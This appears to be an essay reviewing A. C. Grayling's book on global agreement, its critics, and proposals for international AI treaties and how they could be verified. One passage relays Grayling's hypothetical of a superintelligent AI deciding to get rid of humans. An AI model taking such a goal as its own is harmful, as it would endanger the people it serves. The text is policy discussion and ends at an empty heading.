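# Reception and criticism of A. C. Grayling's "For the Good of the World"

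## What the book argues and what it says about AI

*For the Good of the World* is a 2022 book by the British philosopher A. C. Grayling about whether humanity can agree on how to handle climate change, fast-moving technology and injustice. When it came out, Grayling was Master of the New College of the Humanities in London and had written more than thirty books of philosophy, biography and the history of ideas. He had been a newspaper columnist for years and was a vice president of Humanists UK, a charity for non-religious people.

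Oneworld published the British hardback on 3 February 2022 with the subtitle *Is Global Agreement on Global Challenges Possible?* The Australian edition, dated two days earlier, was subtitled *Is a Universal Ethics Possible?* For the paperback of 3 November 2022, the publisher replaced the question with *Why Our Planet's Crises Need Global Agreement Now*. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four weeks later, so the book's discussion of AI predates the chatbots that most readers now think of first.

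Grayling thinks that states will not act together on shared problems unless people of every culture can accept some common set of values, which he calls a universal ethics. *For the Good of the World* follows that reasoning, with a chapter each on climate, technology, and justice and rights, then one on relativism and a last one called "The Solution". Later in 2022 he presented the argument in Auckland, Sydney and Melbourne. His Melbourne talk, which the Wheeler Centre recorded as *A.C. Grayling*, had a blunter title than any of the book's subtitles, a question about whether the whole world could be brought to agree on any of these issues.

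### Three problems and Grayling's Law

Grayling's first chapter concentrates on the worst cases of climate change. At the current rate of emissions, he writes, the average global temperature will rise by 4° Celsius by the end of the century, and United Nations projections of climate refugees run from 200 million to a billion. He argues that even if such outcomes are merely possible, the harm would be so great that the rational course is to prevent them, or at least prepare for them, and that a clear view of the worst case shows how much effort prevention would take. He has little faith in summits as they stand, since emissions rose faster in the decade after governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 than in the decade before.

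He nonetheless regards climate change as possibly the most tractable of the three problems, since people already know what would slow it. He wants a change in how things are made, above all a switch to renewable energy, and a way of sharing the cost. He does not ask the world to produce and consume less, because lifting people out of poverty means more of both. Technology worries him because of its speed. In a talk that the Auckland Writers Festival billed as *Global Challenges, Global Agreement* (2022), he claimed that humanity's technologies are developing faster than its moral and political capacity to deal with them.

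Under justice, Grayling includes gender inequality, the treatment of homosexuality, the legacy of slavery and genocide, civil liberties and poverty. He gives justice a special place because he thinks it explains the failure to deal with the other two problems. In his view, divisions between nations and cultures make each side afraid of falling behind, and that fear blocks any cooperation that requires real sacrifice. In the Sydney lecture, which the UNSW Centre for Ideas published as *How to make a better world*, he made the same point about individuals, arguing that most people have almost no say in what governments do about climate or technology, so their interests carry little weight.

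The obstacle is Grayling's Law, a principle Grayling named after himself. It holds that "anything that CAN be done WILL be done" if the people able to do it stand to gain profit or advantage. Its corollary is that what can be done will not be done if the people able to stop it would bear the costs, economic or otherwise. Grayling set out the principle in *Grayling's Law*, an essay he wrote for the website TheArticle while the book was in progress. The essay had appeared by 15 March 2021, when it was reposted, and in it he says he had already used the name elsewhere. Judging by the passage E. B. Heath quotes in the review *For the Good of the World by A. C. Grayling*, the wording in the book is the same.

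The law assumes two motives. Some actors build a technology because they see use or profit in it, and others because they fear a rival will be the only one to have it. Grayling's usual example is the gene editing of foetuses. A country might outlaw it for fear of creating a caste of enhanced humans, but it would happen anyway because rich parents would find a clinic somewhere. He illustrates the corollary with Donald Trump's withdrawal of the United States from the Paris climate agreement. A serious shift away from fossil fuels was possible, but Trump had the power to obstruct it and a reason to, since his voters included coal miners.

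Grayling accepts self-interest as rational when people govern it by principle and weigh it against other concerns. When it is short-term and knowingly harms others, he writes, it slides by degrees into selfishness, greed and finally crime. He also uses "law" more loosely than a physicist would. According to the essay, such technologies will arrive despite every effort to prevent them, yet in Sydney he called the principle "a pretty iron law, which has to be broken", and he asks his readers to break it.

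### Relativism and a shared morality

Even if governments wanted to put self-interest aside, they would still need to agree on what to protect and what to forbid. Grayling sees a second barrier here, which in the essay he calls ideology, meaning the political, moral and religious commitments that govern whole populations and set them against one another. Relativism, the view that moral standards hold only within a culture and so cannot bind everyone, makes those differences look permanent. Grayling links it with the pessimism of Isaiah Berlin, the twentieth-century historian of ideas, who thought that even liberal values such as liberty and equality would always compete. On this view, the best anyone can hope for is endless negotiation, with frequent outbreaks of violence.

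Grayling's answer starts from human nature. He points out that a modern reader of the *Iliad* immediately recognises Achilles' grief for his friend Patroclus, despite the three thousand years and great cultural differences between them. If people share so much experience, it may be enough to build a morality on. The chapter on relativism develops this idea, and Heath reports that Grayling bases his universal morality on the nervous system all humans share. Grayling grants that the wish for mutual respect between cultures is admirable, but he complains that postmodern thought gives no guidance on the problems people face.

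A universal ethics in this sense does not require everyone to believe the same things. In an interview that Radio New Zealand published as *A.C. Grayling* (2022), Grayling recommended *convivencia*, the Spanish word for the coexistence of Muslims, Jews and Christians in medieval Iberia. People can live peacefully beside neighbours they think are mistaken without becoming relativists. Iain Macwhirter, who reviewed *For the Good of the World* for the Herald in Glasgow, writes that Grayling also broadly upholds the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Grayling acknowledges that many people now see such rights as a Western imposition.

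### Reformed democracy as the remedy

In the short last chapter, Grayling argues that "genuine and effective democracy is the real key to solving the world's problems". Macwhirter quotes this line but was not persuaded. Grayling wants proportional representation, compulsory voting, a voting age of 16 and better-educated electorates, and in the Sydney lecture he added deliberation among citizens. According to Kirkus Reviews, he had already proposed votes at 16 and mandatory voting in his earlier book *Democracy and Its Crisis*, together with full transparency about campaign funding.

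The Sydney lecture gives the fullest account of why voting rules matter to the climate and to weapons. According to the lecture, large majorities tell pollsters that they want action on the climate, but national governments are slow to act because the parties that form them think about the next election and their donors. This fits the corollary, since those who can stop the action are the ones who would pay for it. A government that answered to its whole population would see that working with other governments is in the population's interest. If enough governments saw this, they could act together, and could also restrain multinational corporations and media empires, which no single state can control.

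Grayling favours proportional representation, under which parties win seats roughly in line with their share of the vote, because he thinks no society has a natural majority, only minorities, some of which an election brings together for a while. A legislature that reflects this variety has to bargain, and he argues in the book that coalitions built on compromise are less likely to enact extreme policies. He told the Sydney audience that the Dutch had taken about nine months to form a government after their 2021 election, and that this was "a damn good thing" because the parties had spent the time working out what they could do together. He also blames the two-party contest in the United States, and the first-past-the-post voting behind it, for much of that country's polarisation.

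Deliberative democracy improves voters' judgement, which a change of voting system cannot do. Grayling described the procedure in Sydney. Organisers bring a group of citizens together, give them reliable information and set ground rules, chiefly that people listen to one another's reasons before offering their own opinions. By the end, he said, such groups behave rather like juries, with members changing their minds and reaching joint conclusions that are more considered than their original views. He favoured holding many of these citizens' assemblies, enough to put pressure on public policy from below the national level.

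### What Grayling says about AI

AI is one part of the technology chapter, which according to Heath also covers autonomous weapons, brain-chip interfaces and social and political media. In his essay for TheArticle, Grayling describes most technological development as beneficial and much of the anxiety about AI as misplaced, an instinctive reaction to the unfamiliar. The dangers he takes seriously range from the loss of personal privacy to the undermining of democratic government.

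Personal data connects the two. Users of a free messaging service give it information about themselves in exchange, Grayling explained in Sydney. Companies aggregate the information and sell it to advertisers and political parties, who sort people into groups by profile and send each group messages that nobody else sees. People outside a group therefore can't object to false claims sent to it. The book's example is the 2016 Brexit referendum. Grayling cites newspaper reports that the data firm Cambridge Analytica was instrumental in the result, and insiders' remark that "AI won it for Leave". Macwhirter disputes the accuracy of this passage.

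Grayling worries that brain-chip interfaces, which are implants that read or stimulate the brain, could easily go from treating people to controlling them. Doctors could use them to help patients with epilepsy, Parkinson's disease, severe depression or traumatic memories. But a device that can alter a traumatic memory, he told the Sydney audience, can presumably alter any memory, and one that lifts a patient's mood might also change people's opinions.

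Grayling discussed more speculative matters in the RNZ interview. He cited Oxford research suggesting that AI could leave 45 per cent or more of people without work, and also gave the optimists' reply that new technologies create new jobs. He then described the "singularity", the point at which a machine with general intelligence redesigns itself, gets better at doing so, and far surpasses human intelligence. In the worst case, such a system might decide that human beings were the most destructive thing on the planet and get rid of them. He called it "quite controversial" whether any of this would happen.

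Grayling complains that the public has never discussed any of these examples. He said in Sydney that people have not decided whether they want these technologies or what limits to set, and that they have no way to check whether the experts in charge are behaving well. He thought this lack of discussion was most serious in the case of weapons.

Grayling classifies weapons by the human's role in operating them. A "human-in-the-loop" system has a person operating it, like the armed drones that pilots flew over Afghanistan from an air base in Nevada. A "human-on-the-loop" system runs by itself, but a person watches and can override it. Grayling's example is the anti-missile gun on NATO warships, which fires automatically at an incoming missile unless the person on watch sees that the target is really an airliner off course. When the human is "out of the loop", the weapon finds, selects and attacks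 targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Grayling doubts that the software in these lethal autonomous weapons could make the judgements war requires. For example, it would have to tell whether a soldier stumbling through the smoke and noise of battle with raised hands is surrendering or about to throw a grenade.

He had drawn the same distinctions five years earlier in *The new ethics of war* (2017), an article for Prospect magazine, where he also asked whether the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer or the state would be responsible if a machine went wrong. By 2022 he was stressing how much countries were investing in such weapons. In the lecture he listed the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom, and put the investment at hundreds of millions of dollars. In the essay he also listed India, and put it at hundreds of billions.

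Grayling's Law explains why none of them stops. If a state that dislikes these weapons abstains while its rivals build them, it gives up a military advantage and the weapons come into existence anyway. If its rivals hold back, the law predicts that somebody will still build them, since the first to do so would gain an edge over everyone else. Each government therefore has a reason to go ahead, even if all of them would be safer in a world without such machines. Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma, though Grayling does not use the term in the lecture. He concludes that no individual or single nation can do anything about it. Only an agreement that covers all of humanity could, he writes in the essay, because without one the pressure to keep up in the arms race will be "irresistible".

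That is a stronger demand than he made in 2017. He accepted then that the bans on chemical weapons and nuclear proliferation had partly succeeded, but he argued that military technology in general cannot be contained, and that it would be more useful to make war rarer by making the world fairer.

Grayling now wants the world to unite on a few key issues, with states free to differ on everything else. His model is Britain's wartime coalition, in which rival parties governed together for a single purpose. He told his Sydney audience that, unlike Bertrand Russell, he did not believe in a world government, and he invited them to imagine one run by Boris Johnson or Scott Morrison, until recently the prime ministers of Britain and Australia. The unity he wants depends instead on separate governments, each willing to put the general good of humanity ahead of national and party interest.

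## What reviewers and academics said, and how Grayling answers

Most of the few people who responded publicly to the book accepted Grayling's account of the dangers but doubted his proposed solution. General web searches turn up three reviews, in a Scottish newspaper, an Australian magazine and an Australian reviewing site. Two academics also responded to him at the Sydney lecture. These searches cover academic journals and citation indexes poorly, so scholars may have discussed the book elsewhere.

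### Praise, endorsements and blurbs

Heath wrote the warmest review, which the Queensland Reviewers Collective published in June 2022 and which ends "Highly Recommended". Heath compares Grayling to a librarian putting a pile of dusty books in order, and thinks he makes dense material easy to follow. The review covers many of the book's topics, including the loss of plant and animal species, John Rawls's theory of justice, and Bangladesh's use of small loans and girls' schooling to fight poverty. Heath's reservations are about the last chapter, which "veers towards utopian thinking" and might strike some readers as western-centric. Heath partly answers the second concern by noting that people under controlling regimes often demonstrate for a say in their own affairs, though without much success.

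Bob Moore gave the book four stars out of five in the magazine Good Reading the same month. He praised its good intentions and understood Grayling to be saying that countries could cooperate if they all saw the advantage. But he thought voluntary change unlikely, and he ended by asking what hope there was with self-interested humans in charge. Goodreads readers rated the book slightly lower, with an average of 3.43 out of five from 113 ratings, according to Margins, a site that relays Goodreads scores.

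The best-known people to comment on the book did so in endorsements, which publishers usually gather to help sell a book and which count for less than reviews. Gordon Brown, the former British prime minister, called it a must-read for anyone worried about problems including poverty, populism and weapons proliferation. Sir David King, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, called it "truly excellent" and singled out the chapter on climate change, his own field. Neither man mentioned AI in his endorsement.

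The publisher also uses Macwhirter's largely hostile review to promote the book. The paperback's page at Simon & Schuster, its distributor, quotes Macwhirter praising Grayling's clarity and conviction and calling him one of the good guys. The quotation is accurate, but it stops shortly before Macwhirter complains that everyone already agrees about saving the planet and that he had expected something more profound.

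Two newspaper lines on the same page are general compliments to Grayling. The Sunday Times line, which praises him for "illuminating the knottiness of moral discourse", is not from a review of this book. The online bookseller AbeBooks carries the same line on its listing for *Among the Dead Cities*, which LibraryThing dates to 2006. The biography on that listing describes Grayling as teaching at Birkbeck, the London college he left in 2011, so the line is probably at least a decade older than *For the Good of the World*.

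The Independent's line, which calls Grayling an enthusiastic thinker, is harder to trace. Penguin uses it to promote another of his books, *Philosophy and Life*, and it describes him rather than any particular work. The Australian bookseller Abbey's printed both lines on its listing for the hardback without saying what they referred to, but its listing for one of his later books labels both as comments on *For the Good of the World*. Readers relying on that later listing would think two newspapers had reviewed the book, but at least one of the lines is not from a review of it.

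### Macwhirter's case against the remedy

Macwhirter does not deny the dangers, but he finds little new in Grayling's description of them, which he says sometimes reads like the sum of all newspaper and Hollywood dystopias. He had hoped to learn whether a system of universally accepted values is possible and what it would look like. After pages on Bentham, Locke, Rawls and Nozick, he found that Grayling's answer was proportional representation. He ridicules this as the idea that people could end religious conflict and save the planet by voting Liberal Democrat.

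The joke is slightly unfair. In the lecture recorded by the UNSW Centre for Ideas, Grayling spent much longer on deliberation among citizens than on voting systems, and he mentioned proportional representation only in answer to a question. He had also anticipated the complaint, telling the audience that democracy might seem "a very feeble kind of solution", like telling the passengers on a bus going over a cliff to eat a sandwich.

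Grayling answered that there is no other solution. He said humanity's relationship with the planet will change dramatically in this century or the next, either because people plan the change together or because floods and starvation force it on them. He granted that a planned change was improbable. His argument is a good reason to attempt some kind of joint action, but it doesn't show that the action should be democratic reform.

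Macwhirter also disputes Grayling's expectation that coalitions under proportional representation will produce moderate policies. He argues that small extreme parties often hold the balance of power, citing the far right's place in government in Norway and Finland and its influence in Denmark and Sweden. In Israel, he writes, ultra-orthodox parties demand extreme policies in the occupied territories in return for supporting a larger party. Even where extremists stay out of government, as in Germany, he thinks months of bargaining tend to end in stasis.

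Grayling sees the same bargaining as a virtue, which is why he praised the Dutch for taking nine months to form their coalition. His condition was that the negotiators should not be too driven by ego or party ambition, which he admitted nobody can guarantee. The example looks weaker now, because that government fell in July 2023 over asylum policy, and Geert Wilders's far-right Party for Freedom won the most seats at the next election and joined the coalition that followed. Still, Grayling claims only that coalitions are less prone to extremes than single-party governments, and far-right successes under proportional representation can't refute that without a comparison with countries that use voting systems like those of Britain and the United States.

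Macwhirter next objects to the universal ethics itself. Grayling concedes that many people regard human rights as a Western imposition, and Macwhirter adds that Islamists consider the Universal Declaration incompatible with Sharia. Macwhirter thinks Grayling never resolves this conflict and turns to voting reform instead. Grayling comes closest to a reply when he praises *convivencia*, or coexistence. But coexistence only requires people to leave one another alone, whereas a treaty on weapons or emissions requires them to accept the same limits.

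Grayling could answer that governments may accept a limit on emissions while disagreeing about free speech, and his call for unity on only a few key issues suggests this answer. That position seems more promising, but it makes the universal ethics much less necessary, because governments could sign an emissions treaty out of fear of floods, or of each other, without sharing a morality.

Macwhirter also quotes tweets in which Grayling called Brexit politicians "political vermin" and accused Boris Johnson of mass murder over Covid-19, and he doubts that someone who wrote them can lecture anyone on tolerance. He adds that the book's description of Muslims as the least generally tolerant may offend some readers. The tweets may damage Grayling's credibility as an advocate of mutual respect, but they are irrelevant to whether his proposals would work.

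### The claim that AI won the Brexit vote

Macwhirter's most specific complaint is about the book's Cambridge Analytica example, which rests on reports in the Observer. He calls the example a conspiracy theory and writes that the firm had nothing to do with Brexit.

The claim that AI won the vote for Leave came from Arron Banks, who financed Leave.EU, a campaign group separate from the official Vote Leave. The Canary (2017), a British news site, quoted it from a message in which Banks boasted about his group's reach online, including a video with 13 million views. In the same article, Andy Wigmore, Leave.EU's communications director, denied that the group had ever employed Cambridge Analytica. But *The Great British Brexit Robbery* (2017), an Observer investigation that the European Press Prize later republished, reported that Wigmore had said the firm's owner, Robert Mercer, directed it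 to "help" the Leave campaign.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, investigated for three years and seized Cambridge Analytica's servers. In its final letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) reported no further evidence to change its earlier view that the firm and its parent company, SCL, had taken no part in the referendum campaign. Macwhirter quotes that sentence but stops before its qualification, "beyond some initial enquiries" about data from the anti-EU party UKIP. An annex to the letter adds that the firm appeared to have done limited work for Leave.EU, analysing UKIP's membership data. The ICO concluded that the Facebook data at the centre of the scandal could not have played a part, because the data that reached the firm was about registered US voters.

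The ICO found that Cambridge Analytica had built its models mainly from widely used, freely available software. The models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but the ICO thought they were probably much less accurate for anyone else. It also found internal messages in which staff doubted the models.

Another company, AggregateIQ, did target voters for the Leave side. According to the Observer, Vote Leave spent £3.9 million, more than half its official budget, with the Canadian firm, which had also worked for SCL. The ICO found that AggregateIQ used Vote Leave's data to find similar people through Facebook's standard advertising tools.

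The former Labour MP Ian Lucas (2020), in *Brexit Spin Masters Jump on Unconvincing Cambridge Analytica Conclusions*, objected that the regulator had accepted AggregateIQ's word and had sent Parliament a narrow letter instead of the full report it had promised. But Lucas did not defend the claim that Grayling repeats. He wrote that informed inquirers had never alleged a connection between Cambridge Analytica and the Leave campaigns, which is hard to reconcile with the Observer's reporting. In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2021), an MP pressed the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, on later evidence of closer ties between Cambridge Analytica and AggregateIQ. She stood by her finding that the two companies did not have a close relationship at the time of the referendum.

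Macwhirter is therefore right on the main point, though "nothing to do with Brexit" goes slightly too far. Grayling had time to check, since his book came out sixteen months after the ICO's letter. By then the New Statesman (2020) had also said that evidence was mounting against the idea that the firm had decided either the referendum or Donald Trump's election. This leaves the book without its example of AI deciding a national vote. It doesn't refute Grayling's worry about messages that only their targets see, and Macwhirter himself calls the manipulation of big data a danger.

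### Moss and Walsh in Sydney

The academic response came at an event arranged around the book, so it was friendlier than a journal review might have been. Jeremy Moss, a political philosopher at the University of New South Wales who works on climate justice, joined Grayling on stage after the lecture. The chair, Ann Mossop, asked him how much an ideal such as genuine democracy matters.

Moss defended the book's insistence on a clear framework of values. Without one, he argued, governments put resources in the wrong places and spread the burdens of climate policy unfairly, and people who feel unfairly treated may then reject the policy altogether, as he thought many had done over Brexit. He acknowledged that people seldom realise their values in full, but argued that values can still guide a choice between second-best solutions.

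This is a fair answer to the charge of utopianism. A government that cannot achieve perfect fairness can still use the idea to choose between two imperfect carbon taxes. The answer is a weaker defence of Grayling's remedy, because somebody with power still has to make the second-best choice. Moss came closer to a practical route when he described Australia under its previous federal government, which had no robust net zero target. He said all the states and territories had some sort of target of their own, and together these gave the country one in practice. Grayling welcomed the example and suggested that citizens' assemblies could apply similar pressure from below.

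Mossop read out a question from Toby Walsh, an AI researcher whom she introduced as a leading expert on lethal autonomous weapons. Walsh named two fundamental problems with democracy and asked how to fix them: the tyranny of the majority and the failure to take proper account of externalities, which are costs that a decision imposes on people outside it.

Grayling answered the first by arguing for proportional representation, which would make a society's many minorities bargain with one another. Mossop passed the second to Moss, who agreed that democracies handle it badly. Moss said that Australia causes climate harm to other populations by both exporting and consuming fossil fuels. He said wealthy countries should take responsibility for the harm, but did not say what would make them do so.

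Externalities are the harder problem for Grayling. Proportional representation gives a voice to minorities within a country, but not to a Bangladeshi farmer whose land floods because of Australian coal. Grayling argues that representative governments will cooperate because it is in their own people's interest. That works when the damage comes back to the country that caused it, but if most of it falls abroad or on people not yet born, a perfectly representative government could carry out its voters' wish to let others bear it.

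### Why would those in power agree?

Grayling's Law makes the remedy harder still, because its corollary, that a thing won't be done if it brings costs to those who can stop it, also applies to electoral reform. A party that won its majority under first-past-the-post can stop proportional representation, and would probably lose seats by allowing it. The parties that Grayling blames for slow climate policy would have to vote for his reforms. Moore asked how people who wield power would ever give it up voluntarily. In his RNZ interview Grayling said that people in power need to accept the cost of change, but his corollary implies that they won't.

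Grayling could reply that the law describes a tendency, with exceptions. In the book, he lists its effects alongside competition, rivalry and ignorance as forces working against human survival, which sounds looser than the "iron law" of the Sydney lecture. But the more exceptions he allows, the less the law explains why governments keep building weapons that they would all be safer without.

Grayling would do better to work within his own law. If enough voters punish politicians for blocking a reform, the politicians' self-interest starts to favour change. Much of what Grayling says fits this reading. When a member of the Sydney audience asked how organisations could break the law, he answered that feeling moves people more than argument does, and that stories about individual lives could build "a great swell of sentiment". In Melbourne, he said that getting people to think is the first step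 towards their rising up, a remark the Wheeler Centre used to advertise the recording. He also said that European countries can prosecute a company for corrupt mining deals in Angola if it has a presence in Europe. This makes such deals more expensive for the company and doesn't depend on goodwill.

This pressure must come from people who, by Grayling's own account, have almost no say in what governments do. Heath observes that demonstrations seldom succeed even in democratic states. Grayling needs to explain how a public too weak to change climate policy could change the constitution, but he offers mainly conversation, letters and activism.

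His model for such a change is Britain's wartime coalition. Mossop objected that people have usually united like this to fight other people. Grayling replied that the example shows unity is possible, but conceded that free riders and black marketeers had taken advantage and that the unity might have weakened in a longer war. This did not answer her objection, because Britain had an enemy that threatened everyone at once and a single government that could ration food and conscript workers. Climate change and weapons technology present no such enemy, and no government has such authority over the others.

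Even if democratic reform succeeded completely in one country, the international problem would remain. Grayling's list of states investing in autonomous weapons includes China and Russia, where British or Australian voters have no influence. If his remedy requires those states to become genuine democracies first, it will come too late for weapons already in development. Otherwise, he needs to give democracies and autocracies a reason to trust each other, which better elections in the democracies do not provide.

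The reviewers barely discuss AI, although this difficulty is particularly serious there. Macwhirter mentions it briefly, in his summary of the dangers and in the dispute over Brexit. Moore gives it part of a paragraph on technology, where he asks whether the people producing it can control it. The Sydney event ended before Mossop could reach the audience's questions about AI. The main exception is Heath, who thinks agreement on AI, autonomous weapons and brain implants would be hard enough to make a climate accord "look like an international love fest". He attributes this to the law of self-interest without elaborating, but his point is consistent with Grayling's view that climate change may be the easiest of his three problems to deal with.

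Four years later, Good Reading made the same complaint about another of Grayling's books, *For the People*, which is about defending democracy against authoritarianism. In *For the People by A C Grayling*, Hodge (2026) reports that Grayling again prefers a proportional system, and now also wants independent services to filter online misinformation and constitutions that explicitly direct what governments do. Hodge asked how anyone would achieve these reforms while powerful interests oppose them, and found that Grayling said little about this. He still gave the book four stars, and wondered whether his own expectations were too high.

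## How other proposals for governing AI would secure agreement

Grayling asks governments to put the good of humanity ahead of national advantage. Other proposals for international AI rules would instead change what governments gain or lose, so that even a selfish government would follow the rules. A small game with invented numbers shows the difference.

### A game between two states

Suppose that two states can each build a new weapon or abstain. The numbers show how well each state does, and higher is better.

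| | State B abstains | State B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **State A abstains** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| **State A builds** | A 4, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

If B abstains, A gets 4 by building and 3 by abstaining. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by abstaining. Building is better for A whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore build and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had abstained. This is a simple example of Grayling's Law, which can hold even when neither government is wicked or misinformed.

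An agreement changes these payoffs if inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of catching a state that builds and the penalty is 3 points. Building then carries an expected penalty of 1.5 points. It yields an average of 2.5 points against a rival that abstains, less than the 3 for abstaining, and −0.5 against a rival that builds, less than the 0 for abstaining. Both states therefore abstain, although neither has become more moral. Without the agreement, building gains a state one point whatever its rival does, so any expected penalty above 1 point is enough to deter it. With a penalty of 3 points, inspectors need to catch only slightly more than a third of violators.

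Grayling's remedy is to change what voters value. Suppose there are no inspectors or penalty, and only the public in A comes to value restraint at 2 extra points. A now gets 5 by abstaining if B abstains, and 2 if B builds, so it abstains either way. B still builds, and gets 4. If voters in both states valued restraint this much, both would abstain, which is roughly the world Grayling hopes for. But his reforms would then have to succeed in China and Russia as well as in Britain and Australia.

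Analysts disagree about whether competition over AI is a prisoner's dilemma. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* models it as one, but Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), compare it to a stag hunt, in which hunters do best by cooperating but can each catch a rabbit alone. The table becomes a stag hunt if the lone builder's score falls from 4 to 2, perhaps because the weapon might escape its owner's control. Each state then prefers to abstain as long as it expects the other to abstain, so evidence of the other's restraint matters more than threats. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, go further and argue that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China.

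The answer probably depends on the technology. If only one state had reliable autonomous weapons, it could expect to benefit from them, so the first table seems to fit Grayling's main example. It fits less well for a system that nobody could control.

### What three proposals would limit

Three proposals show how a real agreement might supply the missing inspectors and penalties. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international body that would certify countries, much as existing bodies oversee aviation and shipping. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a treaty drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. *What AI Governance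 Demands* (Palacio, 2026), a Project Syndicate article by a former Spanish foreign minister, proposes an "AI Paris Agreement" modelled on the 2015 climate accord.

| | Who is bound | What it limits | Who checks | Why join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Countries that seek certification | Unlicensed civilian AI above a set scale | An international body, which assesses national regulators | Access to markets and chips |
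| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China, then others | Large training runs and some research | Inspectors on site, and each side's intelligence services | Fear of superintelligence, and sanctions |
| Palacio | As many countries as possible, with duties for companies | Risky systems, under rules that tighten over time | Independent testers and technical bodies | Mutual pressure, and unspecified consequences |

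Both detailed schemes measure AI by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, and both set a threshold of 10²⁴ operations. Trager and colleagues give this as an example of the point at which a developer would need a licence. National regulators would also license data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips and firms that train models on a large scale. The data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed firms.

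Scher and colleagues would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations and allow those between 10²² and 10²⁴ only with approval and monitoring. The cap is severe, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about four times the maximum. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still make specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

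Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, because a treaty that limited only the size of training runs would gradually stop working as better methods achieved the same results with less computing. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, an ability that once took 10²⁴ operations would take little more than 10²² four years later.

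Palacio gives no figures. She wants common definitions, mandatory incident reporting, protection against model theft, and independent testing of systems that pose risks in areas including cybersecurity, biology and military decision-making.

None of the three proposals deals fully with the autonomous weapons that worry Grayling most. Trager and colleagues leave out AI built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. They expect arms control to take longer than civilian rules, which they suggest could serve as a trial for it. The MIRI draft's limits on training would also apply to governments, but a drone that chooses its own targets may need far less training than those limits cover. Palacio includes military systems, but only in a list.

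### How anyone would check

Verifying that parties are keeping an agreement is hard for software, which is easy to copy and hide. The MIRI draft therefore concentrates on chips, because developers of the most advanced AI need thousands of them. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) points out that Nvidia designs most AI chips and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them on machines from a single supplier, ASML.

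Under the draft, governments would find existing chips and track new ones. They would move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (which together cost about $500,000 in 2025) into monitored buildings. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each of the larger permitted training runs. To police research, officials would interview scientists and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

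Such close inspection could expose commercial and military secrets. Trager and colleagues note that states are believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency to learn about nuclear technology. In their scheme, domestic regulators deal with the firms, and the international body judges whether the regulators are doing their job. This protects secrets, but makes it easier for a dishonest government to cheat, because the government controls its own regulator.

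The 50 per cent chance of detection in the game is invented, and the real figure for AI is unknown. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), discusses three approaches to verification, based on oversight, technical proof and computing infrastructure. The researchers report that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) are more confident that outsiders could audit limits on advanced AI development.

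### Why a self-interested government would join

Trager and colleagues rely on trade restrictions. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. A country might have to write these bans into its own law before it could be certified. Punishing a treaty-breaker usually takes political effort, which each government would rather leave to the others. With the bans already in law, punishment would be automatic, and a government would have to make an effort to avoid imposing it.

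This is a direct answer to Grayling's corollary, because it penalizes those who could stop a dangerous technology but fail to act. One precedent is the Financial Action Task Force, which publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Shlomit Wagman applied that precedent to AI in a Fortune commentary (2026).

The trade penalty is weakest against the countries that matter most, the United States and China, because theirs are the markets a small country could not afford to lose. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a key state left, others might follow and the stronger version of the scheme could collapse.

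In a later interview, *How Should We Regulate Rapidly Changing AI Technologies?* (2024), Trager called companies' voluntary safety commitments useful but said they should not be "the end of the road". The same issue came up when AI companies offered the G7 governments a shared system for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the offer if governments and civil society took part and the resulting standards were enforceable.

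Scher and colleagues rely mainly on fear of human extinction. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of it should persuade any government to stop developing superintelligence, but that one country stopping by itself would achieve little. They estimated in 2025 that if America paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pact binding only the two countries might gain a couple of years. Members of the proposed agreement could therefore impose sanctions on anyone trying to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, attack their facilities.

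A government that doubts the danger would see mostly drawbacks in this treaty, and the United States would also give up its lead. The penalties are uncertain too. According to MIRI's summary, the governing council would initially consist of the United States and China and act by unanimous consent, so either could apparently block a ruling against itself. The other would then have to act alone or withdraw with twelve months' notice.

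The main attraction of Palacio's model is that it requires the least of governments at the start. According to Tech Policy Press, the Kyoto Protocol had binding targets, but many countries missed them and the United States never ratified it. The later Paris agreement attracted broad participation with voluntary pledges, regular reviews and pressure from other members.

That pressure may be too weak for an arms race. If the only penalty in the game were embarrassment, which cost 1 point and had the same 50 per cent chance of detection, building while the rival abstained would still score 3.5, compared with 3 for abstaining. Palacio recognises the problem and adds testing, limits and political bodies that could impose consequences. But she does not say what the consequences would be or why Washington and Beijing would accept them. She also models her proposal on the agreement that Trump left,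 which is Grayling's own example of the corollary.

### Tasioulas and the charge of determinism

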